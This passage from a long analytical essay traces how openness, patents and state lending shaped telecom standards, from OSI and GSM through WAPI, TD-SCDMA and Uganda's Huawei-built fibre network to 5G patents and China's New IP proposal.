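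That same year the internet was running out of addresses, and several of its leaders recommended that engineers consider OSI protocols. Hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker, who sat on one of the governing groups at the time, strongly disagrees. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013) says that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and that people were angry because the leaders had picked it before the evaluation was over. If he is right, the engineers were defending their own version of an open process.

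Closed systems also lasted longer than Kurbalija's summary suggests. IBM's design remained dominant in large companies for decades, according to the Computer History Museum. In 1987 Digital Equipment Corporation replaced its own closed protocols with OSI, an open system that lost to TCP/IP. Kurbalija's other example, Linux, did displace expensive systems on servers, but Microsoft's closed Windows remained dominant on desktops. His argument holds up better if "open" means free to use and build on, which TCP/IP was and OSI was not. But TCP/IP was free because the American government had been paying for it since the 1970s. By the mid-1990s its advocates had also taken over the word "open", and they have campaigned for an "open internet" ever since.

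### GSM and its patents

Europe's governments and telephone companies did better with mobile phones. In the early 1980s European countries were introducing incompatible systems, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. A committee of the telephone administrations, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, first met in 1982 to design a common digital system, which was named GSM after the committee. In 1989 the work moved to the new European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which also admitted manufacturers, including American ones such as Motorola.

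The finished GSM standard ran to about 10,000 pages. Its writers made it more detailed than necessary, partly so that newcomers could build equipment from it. Iversen (2001) argues in *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* that such a document is close to a public good in the economic sense. Subscribers could use one phone across Europe, costs fell, and in parts of Bangladesh a single GSM handset served a whole village that had no fixed line.

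But a manufacturer could read all 10,000 pages of the GSM standard and still have no right to make a phone, because the standard relied on essential patents. This was especially awkward because Europe required operators offering the service to use GSM.

The operators tried to solve the problem through their contracts. In 1987 the telephone companies of 15 countries signed a memorandum that coordinated the launch of GSM. They then required their equipment suppliers to license essential patents free of charge within Europe, and on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms" elsewhere. The operators made up the whole European market, so a supplier that refused had no other buyers there.

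Motorola refused anyway, in 1988. It said that it owned between two dozen and thirty essential patents, three times as many as its nearest rival, and it had only a small share of European sales from which to recover its research costs. Both sides appealed to fairness. The operators feared that one company would block a public standard unless it got the terms it wanted. Motorola replied that the operators were jointly dictating terms, like a cartel, and some European suppliers quietly agreed. I find it hard to dismiss either complaint, since a single patent holder can block a standard and a single buyer can force down the price of an invention.

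The free licences never came about. Companies negotiated with one another instead, and Motorola preferred to exchange patents with a few large manufacturers. Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits (2002), in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*, built a database of essential patents from manufacturers' declarations to ETSI and international patent statistics. It held about 140 patents belonging to 23 companies, led by Motorola with 27, Nokia with 19 and Alcatel with 14. Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel together had more than 85 per cent of the GSM equipment market in 1996. The patent count is an imperfect measure, because ETSI does not check whether a declared patent is really essential, and a simple total gives trivial and crucial patents the same weight. Patents also do not fully explain market success, since Ericsson and Siemens declared far fewer than Motorola and still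 sold a great deal to operators they had long supplied.

A hypothetical example shows why exchanging licences favours companies that already own patents. Ten companies hold essential patents, and each asks for 2 per cent of the price of a $200 phone. A newcomer with no patents to trade pays all ten, or $40 a phone. An established manufacturer that has exchanged licences with eight of them pays only the other two, or $8. The newcomer pays $32 more per phone, although the standard is equally available to both companies and no one has refused either a licence.

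Iversen concluded that royalties had not been prohibitive, since GSM spread to many countries despite them. That is true of the system as a whole, but royalties too low to stop GSM from spreading could still keep a small manufacturer out of the business. Iversen's conclusion is therefore compatible with the findings of Bekkers and colleagues on concentration.

In 1993 ETSI tried to set a firmer rule, adopting a policy that would have required members to license essential patents unless they objected early on. American companies complained to the European Commission, and in 1994 ETSI settled for asking holders to declare their patents and promise fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, without defining those terms. Companies also learned to patent more. Bekkers and West (2006), in *The Effect of Strategic Patenting on Cumulative Innovation in UMTS Standardization*, counted 1,227 patents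 declared essential to UMTS, nearly nine times as many as for GSM, the European system that preceded it.

The American company Qualcomm held patents on the radio technique that UMTS used. It threatened to withhold licences unless the Europeans made their design compatible with the one Qualcomm favoured, and American officials took up the dispute as a question of fair access to the European market. Ericsson and Qualcomm settled in 1999, again by exchanging licences.

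### WAPI

Chinese companies entered this business with few patents to exchange, and the government looked for standards of its own, including one for wireless security. Researchers had shown in 2001 that the encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment was easy to break, and the IEEE, a US-based engineering association with members around the world, was preparing a replacement called 802.11i. China developed an alternative, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), and announced in 2003 that all wireless devices sold in the country would have to support it.

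The government kept the encryption method secret and gave it to selected Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to work with one of eleven such companies, according to lecture slides by Ellinger (2006). A foreign chip maker would therefore have had to discuss its designs with a potential competitor. The secrecy also prevented outside experts from looking for flaws in the cipher, which is how cryptographers normally come to trust one.

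The US government objected that the rule discriminated against foreign companies. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. China still had reasons to want its own cipher. The United States had restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000, and a government that has been unable to buy the best version of a security product may not want to depend on the seller again.

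China then asked ISO to make WAPI an international standard through the fast-track procedure, in which members vote on a finished text. The IEEE's 802.11i took the same route. ISO officials moved WAPI from the fast track to a slower one. EE Times reported that the Chinese delegates walked out of a 2005 meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, and accused ISO of favouring the IEEE. WAPI later returned to the fast track, and the two proposals went to a ballot that closed on 8 March 2006.

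Only eight of 25 ISO members supported China's WAPI wireless standard, which needed support from about two-thirds, according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*. The members approved the IEEE's 802.11i. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reported that the Chinese standards group behind WAPI accused the American side of spreading false information about it and breaking ISO's ethics rules. Li Jinliang, a Chinese telecommunications expert, told Xinhua that Intel dominated the market and that a vote for WAPI might have hurt its interests, according to Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI*. InformationWeek quoted an IEEE statement that it was still willing to help fit WAPI into the existing standards.

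Li was right that established companies gained from the vote, but other countries had their own reasons for voting as they did. Their people already owned Wi-Fi equipment, and a second security system would have added cost without connecting them to anyone new. According to the Linux Wireless wiki, China declassified the cipher only in January 2006, so foreign experts had about two months to study it before the ballot closed. When ISO arranged a meeting in the Czech Republic that June to hear China's appeal, the Chinese delegates walked out again, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

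China submitted WAPI again in October 2009, with the cipher now public, and this time won a majority in the January 2010 ballot. The American and British standards bodies led the opposition, arguing that the IEEE kept updating its Wi-Fi standards and that a separate Chinese one would fall out of sync with them. The better result suggests that publication helped. But by then manufacturers around the world had been building 802.11i into their products for years, and the new vote did not persuade them to switch.

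From 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhone officially sold in China, released that autumn, had no Wi-Fi, and a version with both Wi-Fi and WAPI followed in 2010. The rule revived for phones a requirement that the government had shelved in 2004 under American pressure, but by 2009 foreign companies could read the specification.

### TD-SCDMA

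China's own third-generation (3G) mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, was formally as open as GSM. Datang, a state-owned company that grew out of a government research academy, developed it with the German company Siemens. China proposed it to the International Telecommunication Union in 1998, and in 2000 the union accepted it as one of several 3G standards, alongside Europe's WCDMA and the American CDMA2000. Phones and base stations using TD-SCDMA took turns on the same frequencies, so an operator could give more of the time to downloads and did not have to find a matching pair of bands, one for each direction, as the main rivals required.

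China wanted to depend less on foreign technology and to strengthen its own companies, the same motives to which FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* attributed WAPI. GSM had shown what a company without essential patents had to pay. Patents on TD-SCDMA would give Chinese firms something to exchange in licensing deals, even if no other country adopted the standard. They would still owe foreign royalties, because Qualcomm and others held patents on much of the radio technology that all the 3G standards used.

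The United States asked China to let its operators choose their own standard. China promised to do so at the April 2004 trade talks, where it also shelved the WAPI rule. American officials called leaving the choice to operators technology neutrality. It also suited Qualcomm, which could expect royalties whichever standard the operators picked.

The Chinese government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service began. Many observers thought it was giving TD-SCDMA time to mature. Each operator received one standard. China Mobile, by far the largest, got TD-SCDMA, China Unicom got WCDMA and China Telecom got CDMA2000. China could say that all three standards had a place in its market, which was more than Europe had offered when GSM was compulsory there. But the operators had not chosen their standards, and China Mobile probably would not have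 picked TD-SCDMA.

China Mobile's customers had fewer phones to choose from, and Apple did not make an iPhone for its network until the end of 2013. At the end of 2011 the company had about two-thirds of China's mobile subscribers but only about 40 per cent of those on 3G. Hardly any operator abroad adopted its 3G standard, TD-SCDMA. Chinese manufacturers did gain orders and experience from the standard, and China carried its method of sending and receiving in turn on one frequency into 4G. For 4G, China worked through the same international committee as everyone else, foreign manufacturers supported the method early, and operators in Japan and India used it too. That experience also helped prepare Chinese firms for the later contest over 5G.

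### Publication, patents, committees and products

| System | Terms of use | Who shaped it | Products when buyers were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI | Published, but ISO charged for copies | Any interested party, through formal stages | Few and expensive | Lost to TCP/IP by the mid-1990s |
| TCP/IP | Specifications and code free | At first ARPA and its contractors | Many, already connected | Became the internet's standard |
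| GSM | Published, but makers needed patent licences | Telephone administrations, then manufacturers too | In service from the early 1990s | Spread from Europe to much of the world |
| WAPI | Cipher secret until 2006 | The Chinese government and a Chinese industry group | Few, against widespread rival equipment | Largely confined to China |
| TD-SCDMA | Published, but makers needed patent licences | Chinese developers and Siemens, then an international committee | Late, with few phones | Almost entirely confined to China |

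Four of the five systems had published specifications throughout, and two of those four failed to spread. GSM spread despite its patents. OSI came from the committee that admitted the most people, but it lost to TCP/IP, which a small group developed with military funding. The winners had working equipment, at a price buyers would pay, before the alternatives were established. That explains their success much better than openness does, though five cases are too few to prove a rule. Government orders helped when suppliers could fill them with good products, as with GSM, but achieved little for OSI, whose suppliers could not.

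This partly supports people who expect open-weight AI models to prevail, because such models, like TCP/IP, are working products that anyone can load. The comparison is weaker for later versions, because engineers outside ARPA could rewrite and extend the internet's protocols with an ordinary computer, whereas most users of a downloaded model have to wait for a developer to publish the next one.

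## China's Digital Silk Road: connection offered as shared development, 2015 to 2022

While TD-SCDMA failed to find users abroad, Chinese manufacturers were winning foreign orders with equipment built to standards developed elsewhere, and Chinese state banks often lent the customer the money. In 2015 Beijing gave this business a name and a set of principles. On 28 March three government bodies set out the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme to build infrastructure abroad, in the National Development and Reform Commission's *Vision and Actions on Jointly Building Silk Road Economic Belt* (2015). They proposed an "Information Silk Road" of cross-border cables, submarine cables and satellite links, and wanted the participating countries to connect their technical standards. They said the initiative would be "open to all countries" and would abide by market rules.

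Xi added to this vocabulary over the next two years. In December 2015 he told an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, that countries should build a "community of shared future in cyberspace" (the first official translations had "common destiny"). He paired the phrase with cyber sovereignty, each government's right to choose how to regulate the internet on its own territory. At the first Belt and Road Forum, in May 2017, he listed AI, big data, cloud computing and smart cities as fields to turn into "a digital silk road of the 21st century", according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2017). In the same speech, printed in the state magazine Beijing Review, he said that globalisation should be "open, inclusive, balanced and beneficial to all".

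Beijing's openness applied to participation and trade. Any government could join, whatever its politics, without having to change how it treated its own internet users. Nobody promised that equipment from different manufacturers would work together, or that the public could read the loan contracts.

Much of the Digital Silk Road is older than its name. Chinese telecommunications companies expanded abroad under a "go out" policy of 1999, and some of their African projects were given the label only later, partly because the companies wanted Beijing's support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Digital Silk Road and Africa's Technological Future*. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) found that Chinese lending for technology projects in Africa was greater before 2015 than after. Of the $182.28 billion in Chinese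 loans to Africa between 2000 and 2023, $15.67 billion, or 8.6 per cent, went to information and communication technology, a quarter of what energy received (Boston University Global Development Policy Center, 2024).

### How a project worked

A typical project began when a ministry and a Chinese company agreed on what to build. The two governments signed a framework agreement, and the Export-Import Bank of China (Eximbank), a state bank that supports Chinese trade, signed a loan contract with the borrowing government. Its concessional loans, typically at about 2 per cent over 20 years, generally required that the contractor be Chinese and that at least half of the goods and services come from China. Under a turnkey contract, the contractor handled everything from design to a working network, and the bank usually paid it directly. A state agency then ran the network and got spare parts, software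 updates and training from the contractor. To connect more towns, it often returned to the same bank and company.

According to AidData, an American university laboratory that tracks Chinese loans, Tanzania borrowed RMB 700 million from China in 2010 and another $93.77 million in 2013, at an estimated 1 per cent interest, for a national fibre network whose contractors included Huawei. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 234 million government concessional loan*, the bank lent Pakistan that sum in 2014 to cover 85 per cent of the cost of a fibre cable between China and Pakistan, and Huawei was the contractor.

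### Uganda's national network

Uganda's case is unusually well documented, because AidData obtained the loan contracts and Ugandan auditors, members of parliament and newspapers argued over the project for years. The government wanted to link its ministries to one another and its towns to the undersea cables at Mombasa in Kenya. It had relied on satellite links and hoped fibre would halve its spending on them.

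The ICT ministry signed a turnkey contract with Huawei on 6 October 2006 without inviting competing bids, more than nine months before Eximbank signed the first loan. The Daily Monitor's *Museveni stops Shs300b inflated telecom project* reports that Aggrey Awori, a later ICT minister, said he had learnt there was no time for competitive bidding before the 2007 Commonwealth summit in Kampala.

| Phase | Lender and loan | What it paid for |
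|---|---|---|
| 1, 2007 to 2008 | Eximbank, RMB 240 million | Fibre in Kampala and Entebbe, links for 27 ministries and agencies, 168 km to nearby towns |
| 2, 2009 to 2013 | Eximbank, RMB 420 million | About 1,400 km to the east, north and west, a government data centre, 17 transmission sites |
| 3, 2015 to 2017 | Eximbank, RMB 97 million | 756 km towards the Tanzanian and Rwandan borders |
| 4, 2016 to 2022 | World Bank, $75 million | Links to the north-west and to the borders with Congo and South Sudan |
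| 5, from 2023 | Eximbank, about $147 million | 3,604 km of fibre and 51 transmission sites |

The phase 2 loan of RMB 420 million ($61.4 million) ran for 20 years at 2 per cent, and Uganda repaid no principal for the first five, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 420 million loan for Phase 2*. The bank also charged a management fee of 1 per cent and a commitment fee of 0.75 per cent. If Uganda paid only interest for five years and then repaid the principal in fifteen equal annual instalments, it would pay RMB 8.4 million a year at first and about RMB 109 million in interest altogether, compared with about RMB 437 million at 8 per cent. AidData calculates that 53 per cent of the loan was in effect a gift, because the repayments are worth that much less than the money Uganda received.

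Uganda may have lost most of that gift by overpaying for the project. The auditor general, John Muwanga, hired Ernst & Young to examine the first two phases, and reported in 2013 that the government could have saved about $41.9 million. Some of the equipment was unnecessary and still unused, and the government had paid much more per kilometre of fibre than many local telephone companies, some of which had also hired Huawei. The first two loans came to roughly $91 million. If 53 per cent of that was a gift, the gift was worth about $48 million, and the avoidable spending equalled about seven-eighths of it. Both figures are estimates, and the size of the gift depends on what Uganda would otherwise have paid to borrow, but a project's terms can't be judged from a low interest rate without also checking the price.

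The quality of the work was also in dispute. In 2010 the government told Huawei to audit the first phase and repair the faults at its own expense, according to The EastAfrican's *Huawei now ordered to fix fibre-optic errors* (2010). Forensic auditors questioned $2.2 million reportedly spent on repairs, and a parliamentary committee called the work on phase 2 illegal because nobody had authorised it (Daily Monitor's *Government Internet plan runs into trouble*). AidData lists repairs to damage from phase 1 among phase 2's achievements, so Huawei may not have paid for all the repairs.

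President Yoweri Museveni read the auditor's letter in December 2014, eighteen months late, and ordered the prime minister to block the next loan. Less than four months later he signed that loan himself, on a visit to China during which he agreed to loans of up to $4 billion, as the Daily Monitor's *Museveni signs Shs26b loan for internet deal* reported. The signing took place on 31 March 2015, three days after Beijing published its promise to follow market rules. Huawei did the work under a separate turnkey contract that it and the ICT ministry had signed in July 2010 and amended in December 2013.

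Eximbank also asked for more security this time. Uganda had to keep a minimum balance in an account the bank could draw on, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 96.9 million government concessional loan for Phase 3*. The network's revenue had to go first to any payment due on the loan, so in a bad year the Ugandan agency that ran the network would have to pay the bank before it paid for maintenance.

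Uganda's National Information Technology Authority took over the network in 2010 and hired a private company, Soliton Telmec, to maintain it and sell its capacity. The agency also bought firewalls from Juniper and computer systems from Dell, both American companies, to use alongside Huawei's equipment, so that an intruder who got through one company's products would still face another's. The Daily Monitor's *Row erupts over Shs800b internet project* reports that several technical staff lost their jobs in 2024 after objecting to a tender that they believed favoured Huawei for both the fibre and the centre that connects the government's systems. The World Bank funded that tender, so it seems a supplier can keep its advantage even when a different lender pays. The newspaper noted that the Western governments accusing Huawei of espionage had not produced evidence, and the company denies the charge.

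It is hard to argue that only China would lend to Uganda, because the World Bank paid for phase 4 and in 2021 approved another $200 million, of which $60 million was a grant. But the new project did not take effect until May 2023, and a year later the bank had paid out only 9 per cent. Insiders blamed the Ugandan agency's incompetence. Huawei, by contrast, had finished phase 1 within a year of the loan for that phase. In August 2023 the World Bank suspended new funding over an anti-homosexuality law, and within months the government asked parliament to approve the Eximbank loan for phase 5, according to Eye Radio's *Uganda plans 150m China loan to improve its internet*. Ministers said that loan would extend the network's coverage to 83 per cent (UGBusiness, *Uganda seeks 146mn Chinese loan for national fibre optic project*, 2023). By November 2024 the network had 4,299 km of fibre and connected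 1,567 ministries, hospitals, districts and other sites (TechAfrica News, 2024).

### Huawei's and ZTE's share of the market

Journalists often write that Huawei built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks. The German broadcaster DW and Akwagyiram's *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (2026) both use the figure. It goes back at least to March 2019, when Foreign Policy magazine attributed it to Cobus van Staden, a South African researcher, according to 256 Business News' *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets*. Others have since applied it to more than 4G. WeeTracker's *Madagascar's New Commercial 5G Was Built By Ericsson, Not Huawei* (2020) gives "up to 70 percent" as Huawei's share of the continent's 5G market but acknowledges that no statistics confirm it. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, cite 70 per cent both for 5G and for African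 telecommunications as a whole. Van Staden may well have been about right, but the figure deserves little confidence because sources use the same number for different things.

Sales data are more reliable, though they do not show Africa separately. The research firm Omdia ranked Huawei first in radio equipment for mobile networks in three of five world regions: Asia and Oceania, the Middle East and Africa, and Latin America, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025). The smaller Chinese supplier ZTE was one of five companies that together made 93.6 per cent of worldwide sales in 2024 (Omdia's *Market Landscape* (2025)). In Indonesia, Huawei had become the largest supplier by 2022, according to Carter and Carter.

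State loans explain only part of this success. In one year for which Cisse gives figures, China provided $550 million of the $7.1 billion that investors and lenders put into African communications. Most mobile networks belong to companies that choose their own suppliers. Carter and Carter report that Huawei's equipment is generally good and up to 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies and cheap loans. Ericsson's chief executive told analysts that his company would rather lose some contracts than match the most aggressive prices. That is sensible for Ericsson, but it leaves a poor country with one fewer bidder.

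Lower prices helped many people. A contributor to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, wrote that Africans get online with cheap Chinese-built phones and over Chinese-built networks because they cannot afford the alternatives. The Chinese company Transsion sold smartphones for as little as $15. European suppliers can still win contracts. Ericsson built Madagascar's commercial 5G network in 2020. Ethiopia gave ZTE an exclusive contract in 2006, then split its next expansion between ZTE and Huawei in 2013. A year later, it gave part of ZTE's share to Ericsson after a dispute over the cost of upgrades.

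### The cost of switching, and the debt

Digging is usually the most expensive part of a fibre network, and a government that changes supplier keeps its trenches and fibre. Its dependence on the supplier comes from the equipment that sends light down the fibre and the software that manages it. Suppliers have traditionally designed both to work with their own products, and buyers of a turnkey system seldom get documentation good enough for a competitor to take over.

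Suppose a country has 60 transmission sites with one company's equipment and wants 50 more. A rival charges $100,000 a site, but its equipment doesn't work with the old equipment, so the country would have to replace the 60 existing sites too, bringing the total to 110 sites and $11 million. The incumbent can therefore charge almost $220,000 for each of the 50 new sites and still win. If the equipment at every site followed open interfaces, it could charge no more than about $100,000.

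Uganda does not appear to have published an estimate of what replacing Huawei would cost, and the cost would depend on how much old equipment was due for replacement anyway. In the United States, where Congress ordered small telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, the regulator estimated the cost at $4.98 billion. Rich companies elsewhere have also been slow to stop using Huawei. The Spanish operator Telefónica told an American official in 2020 that it would soon have "clean networks" in Brazil and Germany, but IEEE ComSoc reported five years later that Telefónica was still a big Huawei customer in both countries.

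The debts have rarely been large enough to cause a crisis. At the end of 2021 Uganda owed about $44 million on phases 2 and 3, out of a public debt of about $20 billion. Poorer borrowers have had more trouble. Malawi borrowed RMB 155 million at 2 per cent for a fibre network, and in June 2023, fifteen months after the first repayment fell due, it still owed the whole principal (AidData). The Malawian finance ministry said that Eximbank had not approved its request to suspend payments. Cameroon's existing national fibre network had brought neither heavy use nor reliable connections, according to Developing Telecoms' *Cameroon agrees loan from China for fibre optic expansion*, probably because few lines reached homes and offices. The International Monetary Fund rates the country at high risk of debt distress. In March 2026 its president authorised another Eximbank loan, of RMB 1.35 billion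 (about $195 million), as ITWeb Africa's *Cameroon seeks $195 million to expand optic fibre backbone* reported. The new phase may make the existing network more useful by connecting homes and offices, or it may add debt while the network continues to earn little.

Citizens usually can't judge these terms because they can't see them. Researchers spent three years collecting 100 Chinese loan contracts and comparing them with 142 from other creditors. All the Chinese contracts in their sample from 2014 onwards contained or referred to confidentiality clauses. Brad Parks of AidData, who led the collection, described the lenders as "muscular, commercially savvy lenders who want to be paid on time and with interest", according to Devex's *How does China lend?*. That description fits Uganda's repayment account better than the language of shared destiny does. The description also counts against the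 theory that China lends in the hope of a default, since a bank hoping for default would not take such care to get its money back.

### Surveillance, censorship and votes

Carter and Carter, two American political scientists, made the most ambitious attempt to measure the political effects, using 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they predicted how digital repression would have developed without one, then compared the prediction with what happened. The predictions came from a statistical model of countries that had received no projects, fitted to at least five years of the recipient's earlier history. Their measures of repression came from V-Dem, a dataset in which experts on each country rate its politics every year.

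In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased after a Huawei project, by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests over online posts increased by about 10 per cent of that gap. The researchers found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, though some versions of the analysis showed a small rise in filtering. They also found no similar effect from the general growth of internet access or from other Chinese aid. Autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects once population, income and earlier Chinese aid were taken into account.

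The study describes its result as "plausibly causal", which is fair, but a ruler may buy the equipment because he has already decided to clamp down, and even a good prediction from earlier years would not capture that decision. The 153 projects were also worth only about $1.6 billion, a tenth of what Chinese lenders committed to African communications alone. The study is probably better evidence about Huawei's direct deals with governments than about networks such as Uganda's.

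Two other studies are often contrasted. *Connect First, then Suppress* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared communications aid with internet freedom across developing countries. Countries that received more Chinese communications aid had less internet freedom, especially if they were autocracies, while World Bank and American aid showed no such pattern. This is a correlation, and governments that dislike a free internet may prefer a lender that asks no questions about it. Gagliardone (2020), a media scholar who examined trends in Chinese support across Africa and in individual countries, concluded that more Chinese finance had not led to more authoritarianism or to the adoption of a "Chinese model" of the internet. He did not deny that some governments had abused Chinese systems. His conclusion is more compatible with Carter and Carter's than it first appears, because their results also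 depend on the buying government.

In 2018 Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the president's main opponent, and asked Huawei engineers who shared their office to help operate it, according to accounts that Carter and Carter cite. Engineers gave similar help against journalists in Zambia, where an elected government was in power. Huawei has denied the allegations. Weber and Ververis, in *China's Surveillance State*, found 1,799 active Huawei devices capable of filtering internet traffic in 69 countries. Carter and Carter cite evidence that such devices were used for censorship in at least 18 countries. Network operators also use them for ordinary traffic management, so owning one doesn't prove an intention to censor.

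Critics see a more deliberate policy. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a London-based free-expression organisation, argues that the Communist Party has turned companies such as Huawei and ZTE into proxies for its priorities, and that Chinese law requires them to help with censorship and surveillance. At a minimum, cyber sovereignty means that Beijing won't object to how a customer uses the equipment.

Influence over votes is harder to find. Tugendhat and Voo compared the African countries that had borrowed from China for technology with those that publicly supported Huawei's proposals at the International Telecommunication Union in July 2020, and found very little relationship. They thought some governments might have supported the proposals because Chinese diplomats persuaded them or because the proposals suited them. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence institute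 MP-IDSA in 2026, reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have bought Chinese hardware but drawn their digital rules from their own traditions, the EU and the UN. Neither finding rules out quieter favours, such as an abstention or a delayed investigation.

### AI over the same networks

Zawya's *China's Africa lending nearly halved in 2024, shifts to yuan* reports that Chinese loans to Africa moved from large dollar projects towards smaller ones in yuan as they shrank, after defaults in Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia had forced losses on Chinese lenders. The networks remain, and the companies that built them want to sell services over them. GlobalData's *Huawei MBBS Africa* (2025) describes Huawei's attempt to become a "digitalization partner" that helps African operators find new sources of income. These operators need the help because only about 7 per cent of Africa's mobile users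 were on 5G at the end of 2025, and even operators in rich countries struggle to earn a return on it.

*AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) connects China's current offers of AI cooperation to these earlier projects. According to MP-IDSA, Chinese programmes with African governments now include AI alongside cloud computing, telecommunications and education. The old equipment does not force anyone to buy the new services, since fibre carries an American chatbot's answers as well as a Chinese one's, and a ministry can download a model from anywhere. Governments have less choice if one company also supplies the data centre, the chips and the cloud software, because a later government would have to replace all of them to change any one. The Ugandan technicians were arguing about essentially this problem in 2024.

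African operators have also begun to build for themselves. *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), from the mobile industry's trade association GSMA, reports that they are helping to develop language models for a continent with more than 2,000 languages and plan to invest $76 billion in their networks between 2025 and 2030. That is almost five times what Chinese lenders committed to African communications in 24 years. Large data centres are harder to finance. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but President William Ruto confirmed in 2026 that it would not go ahead. Akwagyiram blames the high cost of credit that Western developers face in Africa and the lack of a clear path to profit, and expects governments to rely on a few companies for maintenance, upgrades and training.

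## The contest over 5G and internet protocols, 2018 to 2022

Huawei built most of its networks in Africa and Asia to standards that European and American companies had largely written. By June 2018, when engineers finished the first full 5G standard, Huawei was one of the main authors. American officials urged other governments to keep Huawei's equipment out, and each side then accused the other of undermining openness. Beijing and Huawei called for open markets and an equal voice for every country in setting the internet's rules, while Washington called for trusted suppliers and, soon afterwards, base stations with open interfaces.

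### Who wrote 5G

Engineers write mobile standards in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which ETSI and standards bodies from Asia and North America set up in 1998. Companies send people with written proposals, called contributions, to debate in working groups. The chair of each group looks for a version that no one will keep opposing, and the agreed text goes into the specifications. Mallinson (2022) describes the specifications as a compendium of documents, each covering one part of the system. Companies declare the patents they consider essential to the standard and promise to license them, as they do under ETSI's 1994 rules.

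In 2016 a working group had to choose how 5G phones would correct errors in a weak signal. Huawei backed polar codes, invented by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan, while Qualcomm, Samsung and others preferred an older method called LDPC. The group chose LDPC for users' data, which makes up nearly all the traffic, and polar codes for the short messages that control the connection. When Chinese internet users learned in 2018 that Lenovo, another Chinese company, had at one stage supported LDPC, they denounced it as a traitor. The split between the two codes fits an unnamed source's description, in the trade publication Light Reading, of an "unwritten understanding" in 3GPP that no company may dominate a standard. The source expected Huawei to end up with 8 to 10 per cent of 5G, like any other big company.

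Companies had declared more than 114,000 patents essential to 5G by 2024. A Chinese state institute ranked Huawei first that year with 12.42 per cent of the effective patents, ahead of Qualcomm with 9.43 per cent and LG with 8.25 per cent, according to *Base station related SEP licensing report* (2025). Managing IP's *5G SEP leadership in 2021* estimated how many declared patents were truly essential. It put Huawei's share at 9.3 per cent of the patent families (a family is the set of patents on one invention in different countries) and warned that the real share might be lower.

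Declaring a patent costs almost nothing, and a company that fails to declare one may have trouble enforcing it later, so companies declare any patent that might turn out to be essential. According to IEEE ComSoc's *GreyB study*, about 20 per cent of the declared Nokia patents examined were essential, against 13 per cent of Huawei's and 11 per cent of Ericsson's. At those rates, Nokia would have as many essential patents with 650 declarations as Huawei would with 1,000. Old inventions can also inflate a 5G total. IPlytics' *How to count and valuate SEP declarations and contribution data* (2021) counted a patent again for each mobile generation to which its owner had declared it. The law firm Bird & Bird argued in *The BMWi should not rely on the IPlytics 5G report*, addressed to Germany's economics ministry, that nothing can be learned from declarations alone about who owns the essential patents.

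Contributions are also hard to count fairly, since a paper that corrects a small error may count as much as one that proposes a new way to use an antenna. Gao (2026) reported that Ericsson and Nokia ranked second and third on that measure in January 2026, higher than on other benchmarks. Counts can also understate influence, because they weight crucial and trivial patents equally, as with GSM, and don't show who chaired the meetings.

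Companies use these percentages when they negotiate royalties. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* puts the 5G licensing market at $15 billion. If royalties were proportional to patent counts, the gap between 12.42 and 9.3 per cent would be worth about $470 million a year to Huawei. Huawei can collect royalties even in countries that ban its equipment, but its licensing promise makes it hard to use the patents to exclude competitors.

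The United States could exclude Huawei from a market, but it found in 2019 that it could not exclude the company from work on the 5G standard. In May of that year it restricted American exports to Huawei. Some American engineers then held back in standards meetings for fear that discussing technical details with Huawei's staff would break the law, while Huawei's staff kept contributing. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department exempted standards work from the restriction.

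China also made agreements on standards directly with other governments, many of them Belt and Road partners. By April 2019 it counted 85 such agreements with 49 countries and regions. They typically provide for exchanging and translating standards, and sometimes for accepting each other's. They can help a Chinese contractor build a railway or a power line to Chinese specifications, but they probably matter less for mobile networks, because phones have to follow 3GPP standards in every country. Ruhlig (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said that Europe feared both losing its own influence over standards and having politics split them.

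### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the standards arm of the ITU, a body of governments, to begin work on a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP), the part of TCP/IP that puts an address on each packet of data so that routers can forward it. They called the successor New IP. Only users registered through the ITU's members can access their paper, ITU's *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019). Outsiders learned much of its content from critics such as Sharp (2020), in *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, a discussion paper for the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's engineers.

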